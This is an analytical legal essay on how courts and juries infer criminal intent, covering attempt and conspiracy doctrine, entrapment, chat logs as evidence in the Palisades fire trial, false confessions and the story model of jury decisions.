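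In *Thompson v. State* (2006), the Court of Appeals of Maryland declined to ban flight instructions altogether but held that the judge should not have given one in that case. Warren Thompson had cocaine on him when he ran from the police, and the jury did not know about the drugs. He could explain why he ran only by revealing another crime, which might have prejudiced jurors against him. This problem is likely to recur, because defendants with the best explanation for running, other than guilt of the crime charged, are often guilty of another crime.

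If courts abolished the flight instruction, prosecutors could still prove that a defendant ran and argue about why, and defense lawyers could answer them. Jurors would no longer hear the judge single out flight as a possible sign of guilt, a comment that may make flight seem more important than it is. But they would also lose the judge's warning that flight alone is not enough to prove guilt. A cautionary direction like the one in *Lucas* seems better than silence, at least when the prosecution emphasizes the flight, because it requires jurors to consider innocent reasons before they draw a conclusion.

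## When does preparation show a settled intention to commit a crime?

A person can be guilty of attempting a crime that never took place. Jurors then have no death or missing money from which to infer intent, and each of the defendant's acts may have been lawful on its own. Someone who rents a van, buys rope and visits a bank could be planning a robbery or moving house. The prosecution must usually prove that the defendant was acting in order to commit the crime, even if a less culpable mental state would be enough to convict him of the completed offense. In some American states, for example, a grossly reckless driver who kills someone can be guilty of murder, but if he narrowly misses everyone he is not guilty of attempted murder.

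Courts also require conduct that goes beyond mere preparation, because people abandon plans and the evidence of a plan may be wrong. Courts disagree about how far beyond preparation the defendant must have gone.

### Looking for a man to rob

On January 14, 1927, Charles Rizzo and three other young men drove around the Bronx looking for an employee who was supposed to be carrying a firm's payroll of about $1,200. Two of them had revolvers. Rizzo, whose father was a partner in the firm, was to point the man out. They tried the bank and several building sites but never found him, and the police arrested them at the last site. A jury convicted all four of attempted robbery.

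New York's highest court reversed Rizzo's conviction. Judge Frederick Crane's opinion in *People v. Rizzo* (1927) accepted that Rizzo intended to commit robbery "if he got the chance". But an attempt had to come so close to success that the crime would in all reasonable probability have happened without the interruption. Crane borrowed the phrase "dangerous proximity" for this test, and reasoned that the men could not come dangerously close to robbing someone they had not found. (The other three had not appealed, so they stayed in prison for a crime that the court had just said nobody committed. Crane suggested that the district attorney take their cases to the governor.)

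The men's conduct alone was weak evidence of a plan. Weisberg (2015) reports in *The Story of Rizzo* that Rizzo said the firm owed him $77 in wages and that he was looking for his brother, who worked there as a paymaster. A man owed wages might well ask at the bank and visit the building sites. Most of the evidence against Rizzo came from statements made at the police station, and he made his after an officer hit him with a blackjack. Weisberg suggests that, by requiring conduct close to the crime, the strict test had the unstated benefit of giving police less reason to use questionable methods to get a confession.

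### Must the act reveal its own purpose?

The New Zealand judge John Salmond thought the defendant's conduct should prove the intent on its own. In *R v Barker* (1924), a young man wrote to a boy and went to meet him, but a detective was waiting. The New Zealand Herald (1924) reported that he later admitted he had intended to commit an offense. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for attempted indecent assault, though the sentencing judge called the offense "purely technical" and gave him a year's probation, according to the newspaper's *A Technical Offence* (1924).

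Salmond reasoned that an attempt must show criminal intent "upon its face". If an act looks innocent, other evidence of the person's purpose, such as a confession, cannot turn it into an attempt. A man who buys a box of matches to burn a haystack has not attempted arson, Salmond thought, because people buy matches for many reasons. But the man is guilty of attempted arson if he goes to the haystack, lights a match and blows it out when he sees someone watching.

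Both verdicts seem right, but the reason given for them is wrong. Suppose the man writes to the farmer promising to burn the haystack, then buys matches at the nearest shop. The letter makes his purpose clear but brings him no closer to starting a fire. The English scholar Glanville Williams imagined the reverse case, in which a man fills his pipe beside a haystack and lights a match. If he later admits that the pipe was a pretense, and the jury believes him, it would be absurd to say that he had not attempted arson because he looked like a smoker.

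How clearly an act reveals a purpose is therefore a poor measure of how close the person came to achieving it. *Proximity in Criminal Attempts*, a New Zealand case note, makes a similar objection to Salmond's requirement and describes its results. One man admitted climbing into someone else's car to steal the battery, but a court held that this was not attempted theft because people also get into cars for innocent reasons. New Zealand's Crimes Act 1961 dropped the requirement.

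### A substantial step

The Model Penal Code keeps the useful part of Salmond's idea, which is that conduct can confirm other evidence of intent. Section 5.01 requires a "substantial step" toward the crime that is "strongly corroborative" of a criminal purpose, though the step need not prove that purpose by itself. Conduct that can qualify includes searching for the intended victim, scouting the place and carrying equipment that has no lawful use in the circumstances. The test is meant to focus courts on what the defendant had already done, whereas Crane had focused on what remained to be done.

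The Second Circuit applied a test derived largely from the Code in *United States v. Jackson* (1977), which is unrelated to the heroin case of the same name. Vanessa Hodges had recruited three men to help her rob a Brooklyn bank. On June 14, 1976, they went there with a sawed-off shotgun, decided they needed another man, fetched one and returned. They found the bank too busy and postponed the robbery for a week. The police arrested Hodges over a different robbery, and she told the FBI to expect the men on June 21 in a brown car with a cardboard license plate. Agents saw the car circle the area for some time, stopped it and found two loaded shotguns, masks and handcuffs.

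The court upheld convictions for two attempted robberies. The evidence of June 21 corroborates Hodges's account well. She had an obvious motive to please the government, but she could hardly have guessed the car, the false plate and the day if she had invented the plan. The evidence of June 14 is less convincing, because the group looked at the bank twice that day and each time decided against robbing it. The trial judge called the attempt question "a close one". The Code gives a defense to a person who completely and voluntarily gives up a crime, but not to someone who is only waiting for a better day.

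Not all federal courts apply the test the same way. The commentary to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Attempted Bank Robbery* requires conduct "unequivocally demonstrating" that the crime will happen unless something independent interrupts it, a standard closer to *Rizzo*.

### More than merely preparatory

To be convicted of an attempt under England's *Criminal Attempts Act 1981*, a defendant must intend to commit the crime and do something "more than merely preparatory" toward it. Courts have sometimes applied these words strictly. In *Regina v Campbell* (1991), police arrested a man within a yard of a post office. He was carrying an imitation gun and a threatening note for the cashier, and he admitted he had intended to rob the post office. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted robbery because he had only been preparing to commit the crime.

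Five years later the same court quashed Gary Geddes's conviction for attempted false imprisonment. The LCCSA's *R v Gary William Geddes* (1996) records that he had trespassed on school premises and that the prosecution relied on the contents of his rucksack. The rucksack held a knife, rope and tape. The judges had little doubt about what he intended, but he had not approached any pupil. Lord Bingham, the chief justice, distinguished between trying to commit a crime and only getting ready to. (The Law Commission's 2026 homicide proposals would keep the preparatory-act test for attempted murder.)

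The four tests give different answers on Rizzo's facts:

| Test | What the court must decide | Was Rizzo's search an attempt? |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous proximity | Would the robbery very probably have happened without the arrest? | No, because the men had not found their victim |
| Salmond | Does the conduct reveal its purpose without other evidence? | Probably not, since the guns suggest a crime but not which one |
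| Model Penal Code | Does a substantial step strongly support the other evidence of purpose? | A jury could say yes, because searching for a victim is on the list |
| England | Had the men begun the robbery, or only prepared for it? | Probably not, since Campbell got much closer |

The Code's approach seems the best of these because the police should not have to wait until a gunman reaches the counter. But it relies more on evidence of intent, so a mistake about intent does more harm.

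In the New Zealand case *R v Harpur* (2010), a man who had sent explicit messages about abusing children went to meet a woman who had promised to bring two. She was working with the police, and the children did not exist. Briggs (2018), in *Criminal Attempts*, explains that the Court of Appeal used the strong evidence of intent to decide that waiting at the meeting place was an attempt. The decision was reasonable because the messages made his purpose plain.

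In *Johnston v R*, a father found Johnston, dressed in dark clothes, near the detached room where the father's sixteen-year-old daughter slept. Johnston said he was there to burgle the house. The prosecution relied partly on his two old convictions for sexual violation to show that he intended rape. New Zealand's Supreme Court upheld the finding that his conduct could be an attempt. In a passage reprinted in a textbook update (Oxford University Press, 2018), the court explained that clear intent helps a judge tell whether conduct is preparation or an attempt, but does not turn preparation into an attempt. This is logical when the intent is clear, but Johnston's record helped to prove his intent, which then helped to show that standing in a yard was attempted rape. Briggs warns that a skillful prosecutor could make almost any conduct look guilty this way.

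### Inferring an agreement

Prosecutors can often charge conspiracy, which is an agreement to commit a crime, and so avoid arguing about how close the defendants came to committing it. Many American statutes also require an act by one of the conspirators, but it can be a minor one. Weisberg's view is that the evidence against Rizzo would have proved a conspiracy, but conspiracy was only a misdemeanor under New York law.

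Rizzo's group discussed their plan over a card game. Prosecutors usually have no witness to such a conversation, so they ask jurors to infer the agreement from coordinated conduct. In *R v Murphy* (1837), an English judge told jurors that they could find a conspiracy if two people pursued the same aim, with one doing part of an act and the other completing it.

Inferring an agreement from matching conduct is only as sound as the case against coincidence or a common cause. If two masked men arrive at a bank from different streets at the same moment, they almost certainly arranged it. If two gas stations raise their prices on the same morning, both may be responding to a higher wholesale price. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90 of every 100 pairs with a secret agreement would do this, compared with 60 of every 100 pairs without one. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.5. It would be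 much higher if wholesale prices had fallen, because a station that raised its price alone would expect to lose customers.

### Suppliers who know

A conspirator must intend the crime as well as agree to it, so it is hard to decide whether a seller who knows what a customer will do with the goods is a conspirator. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the defendants had supplied sugar, yeast and cans that ended up with illegal distillers. Judge Learned Hand, in the appeals court, thought that a seller must promote the buyer's venture and "have a stake in its outcome" to be a conspirator. The U.S. Supreme Court also ruled for the sellers, but on the narrower ground that nobody had proved they knew of a conspiracy among the distillers.

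Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*, the Supreme Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a drug company that sold morphine by mail to John Tate, a small-town doctor in South Carolina. An average doctor used about 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, but by late 1939 the company was sending Tate 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month. It had offered bulk discounts, and federal officials had warned it that criminal doctors were using it as a source. The Court stressed that morphine, unlike sugar, was restricted. Tate's medical practice could not explain orders that large, so the company must have known that he was reselling the drug illegally. Its efforts to sell him more are better evidence than the size of his orders that it wanted him to continue.

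*People v. Lauria* (1967), a California appeal, set out when a court may infer intent from a supplier's knowledge. Louis Lauria ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. The court thought that such a supplier might intend the crime in any of these circumstances:

- He has a stake in it, for example because he charges criminals inflated prices.
- His goods or services have no legitimate use.
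- He sells a customer far more than any legitimate use would require, or criminals make up a large share of his business.

None of these applied to Lauria, and the court upheld the dismissal of the charge. All three help to show whether the seller's own plan would fail if the customer's crime did, which is similar to the test that separates purpose from knowledge. If Tate's crime had failed, his supplier would have lost most of its sales to him. Lauria might have kept his customers, since a prostitute who gave up her trade might still have needed someone to answer her telephone.

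The court added that knowledge alone might be enough if the customer's crime was serious. This is hard to defend as an inference of intent, because a shopkeeper does not want a murder more than a burglary just because murder is worse. It makes more sense as a duty not to help with grave crimes, in which case the law should impose that duty openly. American judges had already disagreed on a similar question about accomplices. Hand required a desire that the crime succeed, while Judge John Parker held in 1940 that knowingly making success more likely was enough.

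### Social media, guns and internet piracy

The U.S. Supreme Court has recently considered the same question in civil cases, where the defendants faced damages rather than prison. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), victims of an Islamic State attack sued social media companies for hosting and recommending the group's posts. In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico sued gun manufacturers whose weapons had reached drug cartels. Both claims failed. The social media companies had not given the group special treatment, and Mexico did not identify particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had meant to assist. The Court relied partly on criminal cases to define aiding and abetting, so its reasoning may well influence criminal law.

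The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) concerned an internet provider that received 163,148 notices of copyright infringement on its customers' connections in about two years. The provider cut off 32 subscribers for infringement in that time and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

All nine justices ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of them that a provider intends its customers' infringement only if it encourages infringement or sells a service tailored to it, and that knowing about the infringement is not enough. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought this too narrow. She argued that someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, can intend to help even without wanting anyone shot. But Cox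 knew only which connection had been used, not whether a parent, a guest or a neighbor with the password had used it.

Sotomayor's approach seems to give a better account of how to infer intent. She pointed out that under the majority's rule, a provider could, without liability, serve a customer who says a rival cut him off for years of piracy. Cox's record on unpaid bills shows that it cared more about revenue than about piracy, which is good evidence of indifference. But an indifferent company would have been just as content if its customers had paid their bills and stopped pirating music.

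### When the police supply the opportunity

In an undercover sting, the police may provide the drugs, the buyer or an imaginary victim. They usually have good evidence, often a recording, of what the defendant did. The doubt is whether he would have done anything similar if they had left him alone.

American federal courts address this question through the entrapment defense, which requires that the government induced the crime and that the defendant was not predisposed to commit it. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer, had legally bought two magazines with photographs of naked boys. After Congress changed the law, two government agencies wrote to him for more than two years under the names of five invented organizations and a fictitious pen pal. Some letters presented buying such material as a stand against censorship. He eventually ordered an illegal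 magazine.

The Supreme Court reversed Jacobson's conviction, five to four. It held that prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a defendant was disposed to commit the crime before the government first approached him. Jacobson's earlier purchase showed what interested him, but not that he would break the law to get it. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote in dissent that agents had offered him illegal material only twice and he had ordered it both times.

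The objection to such operations is that the investigators have manufactured the evidence of intent. Pressure weakens that evidence because it makes people who were not predisposed more likely to accept. Suppose that 1 in 20 of the people the police approach is already willing to commit the crime. After one plain offer, 80 of every 100 willing people accept and so do 2 of every 100 others. After two years of persuasion, the figures are 90 and 30. (These numbers are invented too.) The odds that someone who accepts was willing beforehand are

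$$\text{one offer: }\frac{1}{19}\times\frac{80}{2}\approx 2.1 \qquad \text{two years: }\frac{1}{19}\times\frac{90}{30}\approx 0.16$$

The probability falls from about 68% to 14% even though both groups did the same thing, so it matters whether the police had a good reason to choose that person. Even 68% is too low to convict anyone.

Prosecutors often try to prove predisposition with earlier crimes, relying on propensity reasoning that American courts otherwise restrict. In *Sherman v. United States* (1958), an informant met a recovering addict at a doctor's office and repeatedly begged him for drugs. The Supreme Court held that convictions five and nine years old did not show that the man was ready to sell them. The Model Penal Code avoids this inquiry with a test of whether the police used methods likely to persuade people who were not ready to commit the crime. English law has no entrapment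 defense, but a judge can stop a prosecution if the police did more than offer an ordinary opportunity to commit the crime. These approaches control the police better, though they could free a defendant who needed no persuading.

The best evidence of intent in a sting is something the investigators did not prompt. In a 1976 case that the Second Circuit discussed in *Jackson*, an informant drove a gang to a bank in a car supplied by the government and said "let's go" just before the arrests. His words weaken the final moments as evidence of intent, but members of the gang had also stolen masks and gloves and approached the bank with a shotgun. In *Jackson* itself, Hodges, acting for the FBI, telephoned one of the men the day before the planned robbery. He told her he was not going to do it, but he came to the bank anyway.

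## Can a defendant's own words settle what was intended?

In *Jackson*, one of the men said he was not going to rob the bank and then went there anyway, so his conduct showed his plans better than his words did. Jurors still tend to trust what a defendant says about his own intentions, because he knew them best. The trust his words deserve depends largely on when he spoke. Before a crime, people boast, joke and fantasize. Under questioning afterwards, they know what the police suspect and may say whatever they think will end the interview.

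### Before and during the act

Suppose a woman tells a friend on Monday that she will put antifreeze in her husband's whisky on Friday, and on Friday he dies of antifreeze poisoning. Her statement is very strong evidence of intent, because a joke that specific would hardly ever come true by accident. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Mutual Life Insurance Co. v. Hillmon* (1892) that a person's statement of a plan is evidence both of the plan and that the person carried it out.

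If she had said only that she could kill him, the remark would prove much less. Kenrick and Sheets (1993) found in *Homicidal Fantasies* that most of the students they surveyed had imagined killing someone, so such a remark is a very poor predictor of murder. It becomes more useful once the husband has been poisoned, because jurors can then ask how many innocent wives of poisoned men had recently said the same thing.

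A person can describe a crime in detail without intending to commit it. Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer, chatted online about kidnapping, cooking and eating women he knew, including his wife. A jury convicted him in 2013 of conspiring to kidnap, but the trial judge set the verdict aside, and the Second Circuit agreed in *United States v. Valle* (2015). Prosecutors accepted that his chats with 21 people were fantasy but argued that those with three others were real. The majority saw no reliable difference between the two groups of chats. In the supposedly real ones, too, Valle claimed to have equipment he did not own, and the dates set for kidnappings passed without comment. One judge dissented because he thought the jury was entitled to believe the prosecution.

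Fiction causes similar mistakes. At the trial reviewed in *State v. Skinner* (2014), a New Jersey prosecutor read jurors 13 pages of violent rap lyrics by a man accused of attempted murder, many written long before the shooting. The state's highest court observed that nobody would assume Bob Marley had actually shot a sheriff because he sang about it, and held that jurors should not hear such lyrics unless specific details connect them closely to the crime.

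Internet searches seem more candid, since people do not usually expect an audience, but investigators can misread them. At Casey Anthony's murder trial in Florida in 2011, jurors heard that someone using her family's computer had visited a page about chloroform 84 times. The designer of the software that produced this figure later said the correct number was one. Anthony's mother testified that she herself had searched for chloroform. The jury acquitted Anthony of murder.

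Defendants have less time to invent what they say during a crime, but their words are often ambiguous. In 1952 the police were holding nineteen-year-old Derek Bentley on a warehouse roof in London when his companion, Christopher Craig, shot an officer dead. Police officers testified that Bentley had earlier shouted "Let him have it, Chris". The words could have meant that Craig should shoot or that he should hand over the gun, and both young men denied that Bentley had said them. Britain hanged Bentley in 1953, and the Court of Appeal quashed his conviction in 1998.

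### The Palisades fire

A brush fire started above Pacific Palisades, a wealthy part of Los Angeles, shortly after midnight on January 1, 2025. Investigators concluded that it smoldered underground until January 7, when strong winds revived it. The resulting fire killed 12 people and destroyed more than 6,000 homes. Federal prosecutors charged Jonathan Rinderknecht, an Uber driver who had been on the hill the night the brush fire started. According to Claims Journal (2026), they said he had used a barbecue lighter.

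Rinderknecht's conversations with ChatGPT became a large part of the case. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant’s State of Mind*, reports that the lead investigator reviewed more than 8,000 interactions and told jurors that Rinderknecht had used the chatbot as a "diary". He had complained about loneliness, the cost of living and the power of the rich, and asked, "Why am I so angry all the time?" Months before the fire, he had requested images of a city engulfed in flames and floods, and cursed at the chatbot when it told him the scenes were too violent (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect’s Vision of Burning City*, 2026). Prosecutors argued that this showed he wanted revenge on society.

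Judge Anne Hwang told jurors that these records were evidence only of his possible motive, state of mind or intent, not that he had set the fire. That instruction is hard to follow, because the main dispute was whether he had started the fire at all. As with any evidence of motive, the weight of the records depended on how many innocent people have similar conversations, and nobody at the trial could say how many do. A juror who voted to acquit told reporters that she talked to ChatGPT all the time and was angry that prosecutors were attacking his character "for just being human" (WUSF (2026)).

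Some of the evidence also dated from months after the fire. The investigator testified that in the summer of 2025 Rinderknecht asked ChatGPT for the home address of DoorDash's chief executive and said he was going to kill him. Using this to show what Rinderknecht intended on January 1 comes close to propensity reasoning.

#### The cigarette question

Rinderknecht sent the most important message while he was trying to report the fire. He asked ChatGPT whether a person is at fault if a fire starts "because of your cigarettes", and he recorded his phone's screen as he did so. Hannah, Watt and Andone report in *The Palisades Fire arson trial ended in a jury deadlock and mistrial* that prosecutors saw this as an attempt to create evidence of an innocent explanation. The prosecution's behavioral analyst called the question "unnecessary behavior" (California Insider's *Social Isolation, Escalating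 Anger Drove Palisades Arsonist’s Desire for Revenge*).

The question has at least two other explanations. He might have dropped a cigarette and feared that he had caused the fire by accident. Or he might have found a fire that someone else had started and worried that the police would blame him because he was smoking nearby. The screen recording fits the prosecution's explanation best, though a man afraid of false blame might also want a record. Whether he dropped a cigarette or lit the fire deliberately matters legally because the federal arson statutes require malice. Courts have generally read malice to include consciously disregarding the likelihood of a fire, but not mere carelessness.

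The defense argued that New Year's fireworks had caused the fire and that Rinderknecht had behaved like a concerned citizen. He called 911 more than a dozen times, although most of the early calls did not connect. A government agent testified that arsonists call 911 and return to watch. A defense expert replied that he knew of no arsonist who had called repeatedly and then stayed. Neither witness compared how often arsonists and innocent callers behave this way.

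Prosecutors also relied on an interview from January 24, 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that Rinderknecht told investigators where the fire had begun, a detail not yet public, and allegedly lied about where he had been standing. According to the complaint, he could not have known the location unless he had witnessed the fire. That is true, but someone who had only discovered the fire would also have known where it began.

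The first trial ended in a mistrial on June 26, 2026, with ten jurors for acquittal and two for conviction. On November 20, a second jury found the defendant guilty of two arson charges. He faces between five and 40 years in prison and is due to be sentenced on March 17 (Paoletto, 2026, *California man found guilty of starting deadly Palisades Fire*). His lawyer said prosecutors had argued all along that he used a lighter, then introduced a theory about a cigarette at the retrial, and that the change showed their uncertainty.

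The verdict does not show how much the chat logs mattered. Eastman (2026), in *Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial*, reports that jurors cited Rinderknecht's own testimony as key evidence. Near the end of the first trial, his lawyer had said he was not expected to testify (KRDO). If the jurors' account is right, his testimony hurt him more than his private chats did. The Department of Justice's *Former L.A. Resident Found Guilty of Federal Charges* (2026) says he started the fire deliberately. But because of how courts interpret malice, a guilty verdict on these charges does not necessarily mean that every juror thought he acted deliberately.

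### Why innocent people confess

A confession to the police seems more conclusive than a chat log because few people can imagine admitting to a serious crime they did not commit. Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel tested that intuition in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions* (1996). The experimenter warned students that pressing the ALT key would crash the computer, then had them type letters that another person read aloud. When the computer crashed, the experimenter falsely accused them of pressing the key. The experiment varied the typing speed and whether the reader, who was working with the experimenters, claimed to have seen the student press it.

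Overall, 69% signed a confession and 28% came to believe they had done it. All the students who typed fast and faced the false witness signed, and 35% of them invented details of how it had happened. People can easily believe they pressed a key by accident, and doing so carries little penalty, so these percentages don't show how often suspects falsely confess to murder. But the experiment showed that an innocent person can sincerely supply details of an act that never took place.

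In *The Problem of False Confessions in the Post-DNA World* (2004), Steven Drizin and Richard Leo collected 125 confessions that other evidence proved false, for instance because the supposed victim was alive or DNA identified someone else. Most involved murder, and about a third of the suspects were under eighteen. Where the length of the interrogation was known, it averaged about 16 hours, far longer than an ordinary police interview. Exhausted people care more about getting out of the room than about a trial months away, and innocent people may also expect the truth to emerge later.

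By the end of 2024, the National Registry of Exonerations listed more than 3,600 people exonerated in the United States since 1989. About one in eight of those cases involved a false confession. Among the first 375 people cleared by DNA, many of them in murder cases, the proportion was 29%. Nobody knows how many false confessions remain undiscovered, so neither figure is the error rate of confessions in general.

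These figures also leave out most false confessions about intent. DNA can show that the police arrested the wrong person, but it can't reveal whether someone who did commit the act agreed to a false account of what he was thinking.

### When the interrogator supplies the motive

Many American interrogators use minimization, which means offering the suspect a version of the act that sounds less blameworthy. The widely taught Reid technique leads up to a choice such as "Did you plan this, or did it just happen?" Both answers admit the act, and a suspect who chooses the second has also accepted the interrogator's account of his state of mind.

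Kassin and McNall (1991) found that people who read an interrogation transcript containing minimization expected the suspect to receive a lighter sentence, much as they did when the interrogator openly promised leniency. Courts often exclude confessions that follow an explicit promise, but minimization can imply the same promise.

Melissa Russano, Christian Meissner and colleagues (2005) measured the effect on guilty and innocent people. Students worked on some problems with a partner and others alone. The partner, who was working with the researchers, persuaded some students to cheat by sharing an answer. An interrogator then accused every student of cheating.

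| Interrogator's approach | Guilty students who confessed | Innocent students who confessed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tactic | 46% | 6% | 7.7 |
| Offer of a deal | 72% | 14% | 5.1 |
| Minimization | 81% | 18% | 4.5 |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.0 |

Minimization produced more true confessions, which explains why investigators like it. But it also tripled the rate of false confessions, so each confession was weaker evidence of guilt. A confession obtained with both tactics was only about a quarter as strong as one obtained with neither.

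The experiment dealt only with whether students had cheated. *People v. Thomas* (2014), decided by New York's highest court, shows the effect on evidence of intent more clearly. Adrian Thomas's four-month-old son was dying in hospital when the police questioned Thomas for about nine and a half hours. They told him 67 times that what he had done was an accident and 14 times that he would not be arrested. They also said, falsely, that doctors might save the boy if Thomas explained how he had hurt him. Thomas eventually demonstrated throwing the child onto a mattress, and a jury convicted him of murder.

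The court ruled the confession involuntary and ordered a new trial. Defense doctors had attributed the death to an infection, and in 2014 a second jury acquitted him. The police had presented the story as innocent, but throwing a baby down hard, even without wanting to injure him, can show the extreme recklessness that New York treats as murder. A suspect may not know that the milder account still describes a serious crime. In states with a felony murder rule, a man who says his gun went off by accident during a robbery may have confessed to murder.

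Minimization can also help the guilty. A man who planned a killing may accept an interrogator's suggestion that he lost his temper. He then confesses truthfully to the act but gives a false account of his intent, which his lawyer can use to argue for manslaughter.

### Why jurors believe coerced confessions

Mock jurors in Kassin and Sukel's *Coerced Confessions and the Jury* (1997) read versions of a murder trial. Those who read about a confession obtained under heavy pressure recognized that it was involuntary and said it had not affected their decision, but they convicted more often than those whose version had no confession. Wallace and Kassin (2012) found a similar effect among 132 judges when the other evidence was weak. Drizin and Leo found that juries convicted 81% of the false confessors who went to trial in the real cases they studied.

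These results raise a problem for the rule in *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), in which the U.S. Supreme Court allowed appeal courts to uphold a conviction despite a coerced confession if admitting it was a harmless error. Appeal judges must estimate how the jury would have decided without the confession, after reading the confession themselves.

Specific details can make a false confession more convincing. In *The Substance of False Confessions* (2010), Brandon Garrett examined 40 false confessions by people whom DNA later cleared. In 38 of them, according to the police or prosecutors, the suspect had given specific details of the crime, often ones that supposedly only the culprit could know. The most likely source was the police, who can reveal facts through leading questions, photographs or a visit to the scene. Lawyers call this contamination. Accurate details are usually treated as evidence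 that a confession is true, but in a contaminated confession they show only what the interrogator knew.

### Recording, interviewing and deception

A complete recording of an interrogation lets a jury check who first mentioned a fact or a motive. If a detective suggests an accident twenty times before the suspect agrees, jurors can discount the agreement, but not if the recording starts only when the suspect is ready to confess. Recording also seems to change how police question people. In a 2014 experiment by Kassin and colleagues, officers who knew they were on camera used less minimization when questioning people about a staged theft. In a later field experiment, telling real suspects about the camera did not make them less willing to talk. The camera should show both the detective and the suspect, because Daniel Lassiter found in experiments that viewers judge a confession more voluntary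 when they see only the suspect.

English police have recorded interviews with suspects for decades, and roughly thirty American states require recording for at least some serious crimes. In a 2010 review for the American Psychology-Law Society, updated in 2025 as *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0*, Kassin and colleagues recommend recording interrogations in full.

Recording interviews exposes bad questioning but does not give police a better method. In the early 1990s, police in England and Wales adopted PEACE, an information-gathering model in which officers ask for the suspect's full account and then test it against the evidence. A meta-analysis by Meissner and colleagues (2014) found that, in experiments, accusatory methods raised both true and false confessions compared with direct questioning, while information-gathering methods raised true confessions without a similar rise in false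 ones. This is the best argument against the claim that safer interviewing must let guilty people go, although the students accused of cheating in such experiments have less to lose than murder suspects.

Limits on deception address a different cause. In Kassin and Kiechel's experiment, the false witness raised the confession rate among slow typists from 35% to 89%. American police may generally lie to adults about the evidence. In 2021 Illinois became the first state to restrict such lies to suspects under eighteen, and several others have followed. English courts are stricter, and in *R v Mason* (1988) the Court of Appeal quashed a conviction because detectives had falsely told a suspect and his solicitor that they had found his fingerprint. But even where police may not lie about evidence, an interrogator can still suggest that the suspect only meant to frighten someone.

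### What corroboration can confirm

English judges learned from the case of John Perry, a servant, that it is dangerous to rely on a confession alone. After his master, William Harrison, disappeared in Gloucestershire in 1660, Perry said that his mother and brother had murdered Harrison with his help. The authorities hanged all three, but Harrison returned alive in 1662.

Many American states now require some independent evidence that a crime took place before a confession can support a conviction. This rule would have saved the Perrys, but it helps much less when someone really has been murdered and the police question the wrong person. Federal courts, following *Opper v. United States* (1954), instead require independent evidence that the confession is trustworthy. Under either rule, contaminated details can make a false confession look well supported.

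Even uncontaminated details in a confession mostly confirm the act rather than the intent. A man might tell the police that he stabbed his neighbor, threw the knife into a particular pond and had only wanted to frighten him. If divers find the knife there, that is excellent evidence that he was involved, because few innocent people would know where it was. But he would know the location equally well whether he had meant to frighten the neighbor or to kill him, so the discovery doesn't favor either intention (the likelihood ratio is 1). Jurors may still believe what he says he intended because the rest of his statement proved accurate.

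To test that account, investigators need evidence that is more likely under one intention than the other. Suppose the man also says he took the knife from his kitchen in a sudden rage. A receipt showing he bought it the day before, or a message telling a friend what he planned to do with it, would count against him far more than the knife in the pond.

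## How do jurors decide what a defendant was thinking?

A juror who hears that a knife was in a pond, and then that the defendant bought it the day before, probably does not give each fact a likelihood ratio. According to the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, jurors combine the evidence into a story about what happened and then look for the verdict that fits it. Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, divide this process into three stages:

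1. **Building a story.** Witnesses present the evidence out of order and with gaps. Jurors arrange it by time and cause, and fill the gaps from their own experience. They expect a story to have an event that starts it, a goal, an action and consequences.
2. **Learning the verdicts.** The judge explains what each verdict requires, including any mental state. Jurors must learn these abstract definitions in one hearing, and their existing ideas about crimes such as murder can interfere.
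3. **Matching the two.** Jurors choose the verdict that best fits their story. If they believe that a man was pinned against a wall, for example, they must decide whether he was "unable to escape", as a claim of self-defense may require. If the story lacks something a guilty verdict needs, they should acquit.

On this account, jurors infer what the defendant wanted while building the story, often before the judge has defined intent. In interviews, Pennington and Hastie found that people who chose different verdicts had built different stories but did not differ in how they understood the verdicts.

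Jurors are more confident in a story when it explains more of the evidence, when it is consistent, plausible and complete, and when no other story is equally good. How plausible a story seems depends on the juror's experience. Hastie and Pennington, in *The O.J. Simpson Stories* (1996), suggest that Black jurors at Simpson's murder trial found it easier to believe that a racist detective had planted evidence, because they knew of more police misconduct. They admit this is speculation, but it explains how people can disagree about a case without either side misunderstanding the law.

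A coherent story can also be false. Hastie and Pennington warn in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior* that jurors give too little weight to how credible the witnesses are and how strong each inference is.

### Changing only the order of the evidence

The interviews could not show whether stories cause verdicts, because people might choose a verdict and then invent a story to justify it. Pennington and Hastie therefore tried to make one side's story easier to build. They had 130 college students listen to a summary of a real murder trial in which the defendant claimed self-defense. The summary had 50 sentences of prosecution evidence followed by 50 of defense evidence. Each side's sentences came either in the order the events happened or in the order witnesses had originally given them. The students then chose between murder and not guilty.

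| Percentage who chose murder | Defense evidence in story order | Defense evidence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution evidence in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution evidence in witness order | 31% | 63% |

The same hundred sentences therefore produced conviction rates from 31% to 78%. With only about 32 students in each group, the exact rates are uncertain, but a gap of 47 points is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Students who doubted that the defendant meant to kill might have chosen manslaughter, but it was not an option.

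Students who heard both sides in story order were more sure of their verdicts than the other students were. This result fits the theory badly, because under the theory a good rival story should have made them less sure.

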